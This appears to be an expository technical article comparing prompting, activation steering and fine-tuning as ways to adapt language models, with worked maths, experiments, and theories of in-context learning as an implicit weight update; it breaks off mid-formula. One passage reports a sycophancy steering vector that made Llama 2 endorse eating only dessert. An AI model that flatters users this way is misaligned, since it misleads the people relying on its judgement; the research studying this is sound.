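# In-context learning, activation steering and fine-tuning compared as ways to adapt a language model

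## Three places to change a language model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. Training on a great deal of text sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Developers usually then want the trained model to do something more specific, such as perform a new task, use a different tone or make fewer false claims. One way is to put instructions or worked examples in the prompt. Researchers call it in-context learning (ICL) when the model uses these to do a task without any change to its weights. Activation steering alters the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Fine-tuning, the oldest of the three methods, trains the model further, which changes its weights.

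Steering is the newest of the three methods. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports a keyword search of abstracts from the main computational-linguistics conferences and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The number of papers that matched steering keywords rose from 3 in 2020 to 188 in 2025, when about 1,800 matched prompting and about 660 matched fine-tuning.

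Researchers have mostly treated the three methods as separate tools for separate jobs, but it is less clear whether their underlying mechanisms are separate. A model may give much the same answers whether the same sixteen examples are put in its prompt or used to fine-tune it. The prompt may act like a small training run, the prompt and the fine-tuning may both push the model's internal state in the same direction, or two unrelated mechanisms may happen to produce similar answers. The distinction matters in practice because a behaviour produced by one method may extend to more situations, break more easily or last longer than the same behaviour produced by another.

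### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at a position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. It holds hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

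Each layer adds to the stream in two ways. Its attention heads move information between positions: at the end of "the opposite of hot is", a head can copy something about "hot" to the last position, where the model has to produce the next word. The heads in a layer work independently of one another, and each adds its own output. The other part of the layer, the feed-forward part or MLP, processes each position separately. In a formula adapted from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the residual stream h after layer ℓ is

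h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + MLP_ℓ + Σ_j head_(ℓ,j)

where the sum runs over the heads in the layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The weights are the matrices inside the attention heads and MLPs, and they stay the same whatever the text. The model uses them to compute new vectors, called activations, for each text. So there are three places to intervene: the input text, the activations, and the weights.

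### One task by three routes

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) compares ways to make Qwen2.5-0.5B give antonyms. Qwen2.5-0.5B is a small open model with 24 layers, a residual stream of 896 numbers and 494 million weights. Each method used the same sixteen pairs, such as rare and common or late and early, and was tested on 190 other words. Each test prompt had "Input:" and the word on one line, then "Output:" on the next. Without adaptation, the model got none right. On tasks like this, it usually copied the input.

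To adapt the model by prompt, one puts the sixteen pairs before the test word, all in the same format. Attention heads at the final position draw on the pairs, which changes the residual stream there from what it would be for the test word alone. This 16-shot prompt (a shot is one worked example) raised accuracy from zero to 93.6%. Averaged over the six word and number tasks in the study, accuracy was 42.4% with one example, 85.1% with eight and 89.3% with sixteen, but only 89.6% with thirty-two.

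Steering starts from the thought that if the examples work by changing the residual stream, one might record the change and add it back later without the examples. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used just two contrasting prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate, and subtracted the activations of one from those of the other. A single pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs:

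v = (1/|D|) Σ [a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋)]

Here D is a set of questions p, each with an answer c₊ that shows the wanted behaviour and an answer c₋ that shows its opposite, and a_L is the activation at layer L at the position of the answer. The answers were the letters A and B to a multiple-choice question, so the two texts in a pair differed in a single token. Subtracting their activations therefore cancelled most of what was unrelated to the behaviour.

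For antonyms, the natural contrast is between prompts with examples and prompts without them. Skianis and Likas ran the model on each of the sixteen words twice, once alone and once after the other fifteen antonym pairs, and averaged the difference in activations at the last token in one of the middle layers. Averaging differences like this gives an extracted vector. One can also train a steering vector by gradient descent, as in fine-tuning, until the model produces the example outputs.

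Using the vector takes one addition at the chosen layer while the model runs:

h' = h + m·v

The multiplier m sets the vector's strength, and a negative m pushes the other way. When Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector at m = 2 and objected at m = −2. They added the vector at every position after the user's prompt and tested every layer to find where it worked best, which was around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Large multipliers made the text worse. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem when a multiplier is applied to fine-tuned weight changes. Stronger control made the model favour the target concept more but lowered the probability of a coherent answer to the request.

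With the extracted vector, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the right antonym 85.5% of the time. This figure is an average over two random choices of the sixteen pairs, while the other antonym figures average three. Accuracy depends a good deal on how the vector is made. Todd and colleagues added the average activation from antonym prompts, with nothing subtracted, to layer 12 of an older model, GPT-J, and got 24.3%. They did better with function vectors, which they built from the outputs of a few selected attention heads.

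Fine-tuning uses the sixteen pairs as training data. The model processes "Input: rare" and "Output:", and the training program looks up the probability the model gives to "common". The program then computes the gradient, which is used to determine the direction to move each weight to make that answer more probable, and shifts the weights a little. After at most 80 such steps, each updating all the weights, accuracy on the unseen words was 90.5%.

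Most people who fine-tune large models change less than that. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices B and A whose product has the same shape as W:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. A starts random and B starts at zero, so BA is zero when training begins and the model behaves exactly as before. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, which works much like a learning rate. On the antonyms, LoRA reached 90.0%.

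Each method can take this model from never giving an antonym to giving the right one most of the time, but these results don't justify ranking the methods. Their accuracies differ by at most eight points on an easy task, accuracy moved by one to three points with the choice of pairs, and every method except the prompt had its settings chosen using 30 additional labelled words.

### How much each route changes

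Models with several billion weights commonly have weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. Full fine-tuning changes all 16.8 million entries of such a matrix. LoRA at rank r trains r × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers, which is 65,536 at rank 8, or 256 times fewer. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses this width and rank as its example. A steering vector for the matrix's output has 4,096 numbers. A prompt changes no weights, but the model has to process it as extra input, which takes computation and uses up part of the context window.

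The LoRA figure counts only the numbers one trains and stores, but many more change. B and A are thin, but BA is the same size as W, and adding it changes practically every entry of W. Skianis and Likas's smallest fine-tuning run was a rank-1 update to one MLP matrix, in which about 5,800 trained numbers changed 4.4 million entries. Over a whole model, LoRA still uses far more numbers than vectors do. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, count about 40,000 numbers for one vector per layer and 9.2 million for rank-8 LoRA.

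More important than size is what each change can do. Xu and colleagues write steering, LoRA and fine-tuning as cases of one formula for the output of a layer's matrix:

h_next = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

The term b is a bias, a constant that the layer adds whatever its input. A change to the weight matrix contributes ΔW·h, which depends on h, so it can push "hot" one way and "rare" another. A steering vector changes only the bias term, so it pushes every word the same way. It can't encode a list of antonyms; at most it can get the model to use the knowledge of antonyms it already has. Its effect can still differ between words because, as Gröger and colleagues point out, the later layers combine the constant push with a residual stream that depends on the input. How much fine-tuning uses its freedom to push different words in different directions is an empirical question.

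The formula also suggests that the difference between steering and weight editing is partly a matter of where the change is stored. Adding the same vector at every position amounts to changing a bias, which can be saved in the model file. Skianis and Likas did something close to this to get their 85.5%. They changed 896 numbers to write the vector into the output weights of an MLP unit whose activation hardly varies, so the unit added roughly the same vector everywhere, including in text unrelated to the task. Averaged over their six tasks, edits of this kind nearly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

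### Where the change sits and how to undo it

| Route | Numbers for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Where the change sits | When it ends | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0 | In the text the model processes | When the text leaves the context | Delete the text |
| Steering vector | 4,096 | In a small file, with code that adds it on each run | When the code stops adding it | Switch off the code |
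| LoRA | 65,536 | In B and A, either separate or merged into W | When someone removes them | Unload B and A, or subtract BA |
| Full fine-tuning | 16.8 million | In the weights | When someone replaces or retrains the weights | Reload a copy of the original |

The entry for steering needs a qualification, because the effect of steering on a conversation may continue after the vector is removed. In an experiment in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the researchers steered OLMo 3 7B only at the last token of the prompt. The model began its answer with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. One likely reason is that "Sorry" was by then part of the text, and the model continued from it as it would from any prompt. Steering briefly at the start kept most of the control that steering throughout the answer gave, with less damage to general ability.

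LoRA is easy to remove, as Hu and colleagues intended. A developer can subtract BA to recover W, then add another pair of matrices for another task. For GPT-3, storing only the LoRA matrices cut the size of a saved adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Full fine-tuning leaves no small set of matrices to subtract. Ostermann and colleagues treat it as permanent, short of retraining from the base model. That is a little too strong, because a developer who kept the original weights can restore them, but it is true for anyone who received only the fine-tuned model.

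### Generalisation, robustness and persistence

Generalisation is how far a behaviour extends beyond the inputs used to adapt the model. To measure it, one scores the adapted model on a different kind of input. The 190 unseen words are a mild test, since they are the same sort of word in the same format. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a harder test, in which the prompts switch language. For LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, the score for the intended concept did not fall (1.08 on familiar prompts, 1.12 on the new ones), but the loss in following instructions grew from 0.30 to 0.47. That loss is a side effect, meaning any change in behaviour other than the intended one. The loss grew for 11 of the 13 methods compared, and scoring only the intended concept would not have revealed it.

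Robustness is whether the behaviour survives changes that should make no difference, such as another wording or another order of examples. The measure is the drop in score when only the form of the input changes. Switching the language is a borderline case between robustness and generalisation. Skianis and Likas tested five new wordings, including "Question:" and "Answer:" in place of "Input:" and "Output:". Averaged over the six tasks, LoRA fell from 87.9% to 29.8% and training all weights from 86.5% to 24.7%, while the 16-shot prompt fell only from 89.3% to 79.9%. The test favoured prompting, because the researchers rewrote the sixteen examples in each new wording, which showed the model the new format, while the fine-tuned models had no such help. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what changed and which methods could adjust to it.

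Persistence is how much of the behaviour remains after a given length of conversation or a given amount of further training. It helps to measure the behaviour and the edit separately. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model in routine ways. The weight edits persisted even in runs where the steered behaviour reverted. A persistent change can also be easy to undo. For example, a merged LoRA update can stay in place for years and still be removed with one subtraction.

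Ostermann and colleagues propose a longer list of eight criteria, which does not include persistence. Reliability is stable behaviour under repeated trials and varied input, which covers most of robustness. Generalisation has roughly the meaning given above. Specificity is the absence of spillover into other behaviours. Compute efficiency and data efficiency describe how much compute and data a method needs. Composability is whether several adaptations work together, and usability is how easy a method is to apply. Reversibility is how completely the change can be undone.

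They also rate the methods, with a plus for a strength commonly demonstrated in the literature, a minus for a limitation regularly reported there, and a zero for mixed or thin evidence.

| Criterion | Prompting | Extracted vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Compute efficiency | + | + | + | − |
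| Data efficiency | + | + | 0 | − |
| Composability | + | 0 | + | − |
| Usability | + | 0 | − | − |
| Reversibility | + | + | + | − |

Ostermann and colleagues based these judgements on earlier papers, ran no experiments for them, and call them "indicative rather than definitive". Some have thin support. They give fine-tuning a plus for generalisation because modern models have broad abilities after their whole post-training, which is weak evidence of how well a small fine-tuning run on one task would generalise. They also give LoRA a plus for composability in the detailed ratings, but in the main text they call combining several LoRA modules cleanly a continuing challenge.

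## Proofs that context can act as a weight update, and tests of the idea

Most of the work on whether a prompt acts like a small training run is mathematical, and most of the experiments replace language with a much simpler task, linear regression. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) established this setup. For each prompt, the researchers drew a random vector w of 20 numbers. The correct answer for an input x was the dot product of w and x, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The prompt gave several inputs with their answers, then a final input, the query, without one. Since w was random, a transformer trained on such prompts had to estimate it from the examples. The best method for this task, least squares, is known, so researchers can compare a transformer's predictions with those of standard algorithms.

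### A gradient step inside an attention layer

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) found weights that make a single attention layer give exactly the prediction that one training step would give. Suppose the prompt holds two (x, y) examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query x = 3. The examples follow y = 2x, so the right answer is 6.

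Take the training step first. The model to train is y = Wx, with W = 0 at the start. Its errors on the two examples, Wx − y, are −2 and −4. Gradient descent on the squared error multiplies each error by its input, adds the results and moves W the opposite way:

ΔW = −0.1 × [(−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2)] = 1

The step size of 0.1 applies to the sum over examples. Von Oswald and colleagues average over the examples instead, so the equivalent learning rate in their formula is 0.2. W is now 1, and the prediction for the query is 1 × 3 = 3.

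An attention head gets to the same number without touching W. A head computes a key and a value from each earlier token, multiplies each key by a vector from the current token to get a score, and adds up the values in proportion to their scores. In the constructed layer, the key is an example's input and the value is its error, apart from a minus sign that a later projection supplies. The keys are 1 and 2, the values are 2 and 4, and the query 3 gives scores of 3 and 6:

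0.1 × [(2 × 3) + (4 × 6)] = 3

Training and attention add up the same products in a different order. Training combines the errors with the inputs and then applies the result to the query, while attention compares the inputs with the query and then multiplies by the errors. For vectors, the identity is (Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ)x = Σ eᵢ(xᵢᵀx).

The constructed layer omits the softmax that attention heads in language models use to turn scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head with softmax would return a weighted average of the values 2 and 4, which stays between 2 and 4 however large the query is, but the prediction after a gradient step grows in proportion to the query. Attention without the softmax is called linear attention, and much of the theory of in-context learning depends on it.

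A construction proves only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would find them, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples each. They compared it on 10,000 new tasks with a single gradient step that used a tuned learning rate. The two had the same loss, and the linear rules they produced from the same prompt were almost identical. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones, after a correction for scale, left the loss unchanged. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than those in training. This last result is strong evidence because two unrelated algorithms may well agree on familiar inputs, but there is no reason to expect them to make the same errors on unfamiliar ones.

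The match was looser in more realistic networks. Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, so the researchers compared them with GD++, an improved version of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement was worse with softmax and layer normalisation. The construction also needs each example's input and answer to be in one token. When they came in alternating tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because its first layer was used to copy each answer to the token that held its input. The researchers expected to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

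In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) studied the same task at about the same time. They proved that a transformer can carry out gradient steps, and that a wider one can compute the exact solution to ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) one example at a time. The 16-layer transformer they trained matched ordinary least squares closely and one gradient step much less well.

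In the worked example, repeated steps of gradient descent bring the prediction to the least-squares answer, 6. The second step takes it from 3 to 4.5, and the third to 5.25. If a deep network predicts 6, it may have taken many gradient steps or found the solution in some other way, and we can't tell which from its predictions. Akyürek and colleagues also decoded the estimated w from the network's late layers, but this could be possible with any method that estimates w.

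The first attempt to carry the idea over to large language models came from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They dropped the softmax from a standard attention head and wrote its output for a vector q as

(W₀ + ΔW)q, with ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Here W₀ comes from the text of the question, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values of the tokens in the examples. Dai and colleagues therefore described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. However, linear attention over any extra tokens has this form, whether or not the model learns anything from them. The sum is a gradient step only if the values are the errors of some model on some loss. In the regression layer, the values were errors because someone had chosen the weights to make them so. The algebra of Dai and colleagues doesn't show that the values are errors in a language model.

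### Context as a rank-one change to the MLP

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, got rid of the linear-attention assumption by looking for the weight change in a different place, the MLP that follows the attention heads. Their proof takes a few lines. Let a be the attention output at the last token when the model processes that token alone, and let a + δ be the output when the context comes before it. So δ is the whole effect of the context at this point. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. The question is whether some changed matrix W + M would give the same result from a alone:

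(W + M)a = W(a + δ), which requires Ma = Wδ

This matrix meets the requirement:

M = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying the update by a gives Wδ · (aᵀa)/‖a‖², which equals Wδ because aᵀa = ‖a‖². The rest of the MLP then has the same input as before and produces the same output. Such an update exists for any context as long as a isn't zero.

M is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank 1, like a LoRA update with r = 1. Other matrices also satisfy Ma = Wδ, but Dherin and colleagues choose M because the sum of its squared entries is the smallest possible. M also does not change the layer's response to any vector at right angles to a.

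For a two-dimensional example, let W have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 2), let a = (2, 0), and let the context add δ = (1, 2) to a. With the context, the MLP's first multiplication gives W(3, 2) = (5, 4). To get the same result without the context, we add a matrix M to W. M is the column Wδ = (3, 4) times the row (2, 0), divided by ‖a‖² = 4, so its rows are (1.5, 0) and (2, 0). W + M then has the rows (2.5, 1) and (2, 2), and multiplying it by a = (2, 0) gives (5, 4).

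In a full transformer layer, the attention output also goes around the MLP, straight into the residual stream. Changing the MLP's weights does not restore δ on that path, so the theorem for full layers also adds δ to the bias at the MLP's output. Replacing the context exactly therefore takes both a rank-one weight change and an added vector. Dherin and colleagues point out that the vector resembles a steering vector and that the weight change resembles the edits researchers use to change single facts in a model. They call the update implicit because the model never computes it. Finding it requires running the model both with and without the context.

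The researchers checked the formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They computed the updates for every layer, then compared the patched network, given only the query, with the original network, given the whole prompt. The layer outputs agreed to about 10⁻⁶. Since the equality is a theorem, the check mainly shows that rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

### From simplified layers to Gemma and Llama

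The original proof covered layers somewhat simpler than those in use. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended it to every token position, to every layer, and to layers that normalise their inputs in the usual way. In their version, f is the full input to the MLP without the context and g is the input with it, and the weight change is

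ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

They confirmed it on a five-layer regression transformer. Their formula holds for any two vectors f and g, wherever they come from, so the result depends little on attention.

Models such as Llama and Gemma have no bias at the end of the MLP to which the vector can be added. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) found that other parameters can be changed instead. In Llama and Falcon, the MLP's last weight matrix gets its own rank-one change. Gemma normalises the MLP's output and multiplies each entry by a trained scale, so the change is made to those scales. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs, each active MLP gets part of the change.

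To patch a whole network, Goldwaser and colleagues first run it with the full context and record every layer's output. They then run it on the current token alone and change the first layer so that its output matches the recording. They feed that output into the second layer, change that layer in the same way, and repeat the process for each remaining layer.

One test of the method used Gemma 3 1B and a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars by a slightly annoyed robot. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model produced the same tokens without the prompt as the original did with it. With the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, 87.5% of tokens matched. The errors came from the changes to Gemma's scales, because the formula for them divides by MLP outputs that can be close to zero. A version that changes the scales less restored 100% agreement. Falcon did not have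 this problem. The method also worked when the context was an image.

### A different update for every token

In these experiments Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute all the patches for every new token, because M depends on a, and a depends on the token the model is processing. In the two-dimensional case, suppose another query has the attention output (0, 1). M times (0, 1) is zero, so for this query the patched layer behaves as if there were no context. If the context also matters here, the query needs another patch.

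Fine-tuning produces one weight change and uses it for every later input. The theorem gives a separate change for each token in each layer, and one can compute it only after running the model on the context it is meant to replace. So the theorem shows that for each test word, some retrained model gives the same output as the original model with sixteen antonym pairs in its prompt, but not that a single retrained model does this for every test word.

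Dherin and colleagues tested how much of this variety a single patch can capture. They fixed one context, computed the exact patches for up to 100 calibration queries, and used least squares to find the single matrix that best reproduced their effects. Then they applied it to 100 other queries. With few calibration queries, the patch fitted those queries but did poorly on the others. As the number of calibration queries grew, the gap between the two sets narrowed and the patched outputs came close to those of the full model.

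This worked on a single-layer transformer trained on linear regression, which may be an unusually easy case. The static patch has to map each query's a to that query's Wδ, so it can succeed only if the context's effect depends nearly linearly on the query. The exact theorem does not guarantee this for language, though Goldwaser and colleagues mention concurrent work that builds reusable patches for language models.

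The exact updates also don't show where in the network any learning takes place. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight changes would give the same output, and that in principle changing only the last layer would be enough. They prefer small rank-one changes spread over all the layers because these are easier to interpret and compute. This is a sensible choice, but the model's computation gives no reason to prefer it. They acknowledge that being able to express a context as weight changes doesn't imply that a transformer runs a learning algorithm.

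### How much gradient descent there is in the theorem

Dherin and colleagues connect their updates to gradient descent. Adding the context one token at a time and computing the update after each token gives a sequence of matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. They prove that each change from one matrix to the next is a gradient step on some loss, with a learning rate of 1/‖a‖².

Any sequence of weight updates can be written as gradient descent if the loss is allowed to change at every step. For any matrix G and learning rate h, define the loss as −trace(GᵀW)/h. Its gradient is −G/h, so a step of size h changes W by exactly G. Even a random walk through the space of weights is gradient descent in this sense. The researchers acknowledge this in a remark, where they call the gradient-descent form an algebraic consequence of adding updates together. They say the substance of the result is that each step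 measures how much the newest token changed the attention output, so the step is zero when the token changes nothing.

The result also holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones. An untrained network can't learn from examples, yet its contexts have implicit updates as exact as those of a trained model. The network doesn't have to be a transformer either. The theorem still applied when Dherin and colleagues replaced the attention heads with a recurrent network, which processes its input one token at a time and tends to be worse at in-context learning. With attention, the updates shrank towards zero as the prompt grew longer, but with the recurrent network they kept fluctuating. The existence of an implicit update therefore can't explain why one network learns from its prompt and another doesn't.

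Dherin and colleagues had to return to linear attention and choose the weights by hand to get a gradient step on the actual task. The implicit update is then one step of gradient descent on the squared error over all the examples, the same as in the earlier construction.

They also have some evidence for ordinary softmax attention. They gave a trained regression transformer a growing number of examples in its prompt and computed the implicit updates. They also fine-tuned the MLP weights of a copy on the same examples, one by one. The error on test queries fell in a similar way in both, and the two sets of updates pointed in similar directions. Unlike the theorem, this comparison could have failed, so it is evidence about how in-context learning works, at least on linear regression.

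### Comparisons in language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) criticize the literature for conflating two claims. The first is that there are weights with which a transformer performs gradient descent on its prompt, which the regression constructions prove. The second is that language models, which were not trained on rows of regression examples, ended up with such weights. Testing the second claim requires measurements on language models.

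Dai and colleagues tested the idea on two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They prompted the models with up to 32 examples from each of six text-classification datasets. They also fine-tuned the models on the same examples, for one pass in the same order, changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. Of the test items that the fine-tuned models got right and the unadapted models got wrong, the prompted models got 85.56% and 89.39% right, respectively.

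These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompted models were right most of the time anyway. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the smaller model with examples in its prompt got 92.7% of all items right and 91.84% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. The overlap is stronger evidence on SST-5, a harder dataset with five labels, where the corresponding figures were 45.0% and 66.67%. The methods also differed a good deal in accuracy, as fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score on SST-2 only from 70.5% to 73.9%.

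In a second measurement, Dai and colleagues calculated the cosine between the change the prompt made to each layer's attention outputs and the change fine-tuning made. A cosine of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The averages were 0.186 and 0.225 for the two models, compared with almost exactly zero for random changes.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found two faults in this. The first was that Dai and colleagues had scaled every activation to length one before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose two unrelated random vectors r and r′, each √3 times as long as an activation z, are added to z separately. The cosine between the two changes should be zero. After scaling, however, the differences point along r − z and r′ − z, and the shared −z gives them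 a cosine of 1/4. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average similarity for the smaller model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The comparison also lacked a good baseline. Deutch and colleagues repeated it on a model with random weights, which can't learn in context. Averaged over five datasets, that model's similarity score was about 0.09, the same as the trained model's, so the score can't be evidence of how in-context learning works. The trained model scored higher, 0.22 against 0.15, on a measure of how the attention weights change, but most of that lead came from SST-5.

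Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to expect in-context learning and fine-tuning to differ. When a model processes examples in a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on the layers before it. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on the gradient, which comes back through all the layers after it. They tried a form of training without this dependence, in which each layer learns from its own early guess at the answer. The average cosine rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low. However, all these measures test only for a layer-by-layer match, so they could miss a looser correspondence.

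Shen and colleagues argued that in-context learning and gradient descent are not the same algorithm, because they would then be equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over the examples, so their order has no effect, but order does matter in a prompt. In LLaMA-7B, with eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, the output probabilities varied much more with prompting than with fine-tuning. This was also true when fine-tuning used either of two standard training methods that can depend on order.

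The argument is sound against batch gradient descent, which the regression layer implements, but it doesn't apply to the rank-one theorem, which makes no prediction about order. Dherin and colleagues define the update from the model's own attention outputs, so if a new order changes those outputs, the update changes to match.

Two of their other objections concern the weights the constructions need. More than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, and LLaMA's matrices are not nearly that sparse. I don't find this very convincing, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and matrices full of nonzero entries can have the same product as sparse ones.

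The stronger objection is that GPT-J's weights kept changing over a stretch of its training while its ability to learn from examples in its prompt stayed about the same. That ability therefore can't depend on one particular setting of the weights.

Shen and colleagues also compared outputs directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples that they put in its prompt, then compared the ten tokens each version gave the highest probability. The prompted and fine-tuned models shared fewer of these tokens than two models prompted with the examples in different orders. But most pairs of fine-tuned models, trained with different learning rates or for different lengths of time, also shared few, so by this test two fine-tuning runs usually aren't equivalent to each other either.

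Prompting was usually more accurate than fine-tuning on the same few examples, and fine-tuning needed far more data to catch up. Fine-tuning on 8 examples reached 42% accuracy on the news dataset and 49% on SST-2, and with 512 examples it reached 69% and 75%. The size of the gap must depend on the task and the training settings, because fine-tuning nearly matched prompting on the antonyms.

### Bayesian and kernel accounts of the same behaviour

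Shen and colleagues suspect that a language model uses the examples mainly to recognise a task it already knows from pretraining. This is the intuition behind Bayesian accounts of in-context learning. A Bayesian predictor starts with a range of possible tasks, weights each by how well it fits the examples, and averages their answers.

For the two earlier examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), the prediction depends on which tasks are considered possible. Both Bayesian rows below assume the answers contain random noise with variance 1.

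| Procedure | Resulting slope | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step from 0, step size 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Least squares | 2 | 6 |
| Bayesian, any slope possible, those near 0 more likely (ridge regression) | 1.67 | 5 |
| Bayesian, only slopes 1 and 4 possible | 1.00 | 3.0 |

The last predictor has memorised two tasks and uses the one that fits less badly. It gives nearly the same answer as the gradient step, but for an unrelated reason. Telling such procedures apart requires varying the prompts or the training tasks.

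*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the number of regression tasks used to train transformers. Transformers trained on up to about 64 different tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, performing close to optimally on the training tasks but failing to solve new ones. Above roughly 2,900 tasks, they learned much as if they had been given unlimited tasks, and they could solve new ones too. Their predictions then differed from the best Bayesian answer for the tasks in their training data.

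This is puzzling, because training rewards only performance on the training tasks, and the memorising predictor is the best possible one for any finite list of tasks. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation based on a much simpler learner, kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new case from the training cases, using a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. Here each case is an entire prompt, joined into one long vector. The method has no attention heads and, unlike a neural network, doesn't learn internal features.

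It can nevertheless learn regression in context. Turnbull and Simon worked out mathematically which parts of the memorising solution it picks up as the number of training prompts grows, and found that simple polynomials come first. At the start it applies the average of the training tasks to every query. Next it learns a term of degree three, which is roughly

c · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query)

with a constant c. This is enough to solve new tasks approximately. With still more data it learns terms of higher degree, which depend on the particular tasks in the training set, and its performance on new tasks gets worse again. On this account a model that generalises is one that hasn't finished memorising. That would explain why other researchers have seen in-context learning appear during training and later fade.

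The degree-three term is also the prediction after one gradient step from a starting weight of zero. For the two examples and the query 3, the sum is (2 × 1 × 3) + (4 × 2 × 3) = 30, and with c = 0.1 the prediction is 3. Kernel regression produces this term without taking a gradient step on the examples, because the term is the simplest useful polynomial for the task. So predictions that resemble those of a gradient step are, on their own, poor evidence that a network runs gradient descent internally. The evidence is better for the single linear attention layer, because its trained weights also matched the construction.

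Turnbull and Simon also doubt that the number of training tasks is what matters. In their theory, memorising depends on how far the collection of tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution, and a larger random collection departs less. They tested this with just four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to average zero and spread equally in all directions. A network with fixed random features learned from these to solve new tasks almost perfectly, and it had still not memorised the original four after a billion training prompts.

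Transformers do develop features, so the theory might not have applied to them. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on different sets of 256 tasks. The sets differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. All the transformers first came close to the general solution, but those trained on an ordinary random set then began to memorise. Memorisation began later when the excess kurtosis was cut to 30% of its usual value, and with no excess kurtosis the transformer kept solving new tasks throughout the run. The theory had predicted this order. It covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and Turnbull and Simon leave extending it to natural language for future work.

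## Experiments on the attention heads that carry a task

Researchers study how a language model uses the examples in its prompt by changing one part of the model while it runs and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they record an activation on one prompt and copy it into the model while the model processes another. In ablation, they remove a component's output, usually by replacing it with its average over many prompts. Most of this work concerns attention heads, because only they can move information from the examples to the position where the model answers.

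### How to build a function vector

In 2023 Todd and colleagues used patching to find the heads that carry information about a task to the last token. For antonyms, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on many prompts that contain antonym pairs and then a new word. Keep the prompts it answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make broken prompts by shuffling the answers, so that "hot" may come with "slow". The model then gives the right antonym a lower probability.
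3. Run the model on a broken prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right antonym rises. Do the same for every other head.
4. Average these rises over many prompts and tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Add up the step 1 averages of the best heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.

If ā is a head's average output on correct prompts, the score in step 3 and the vector in step 5 are

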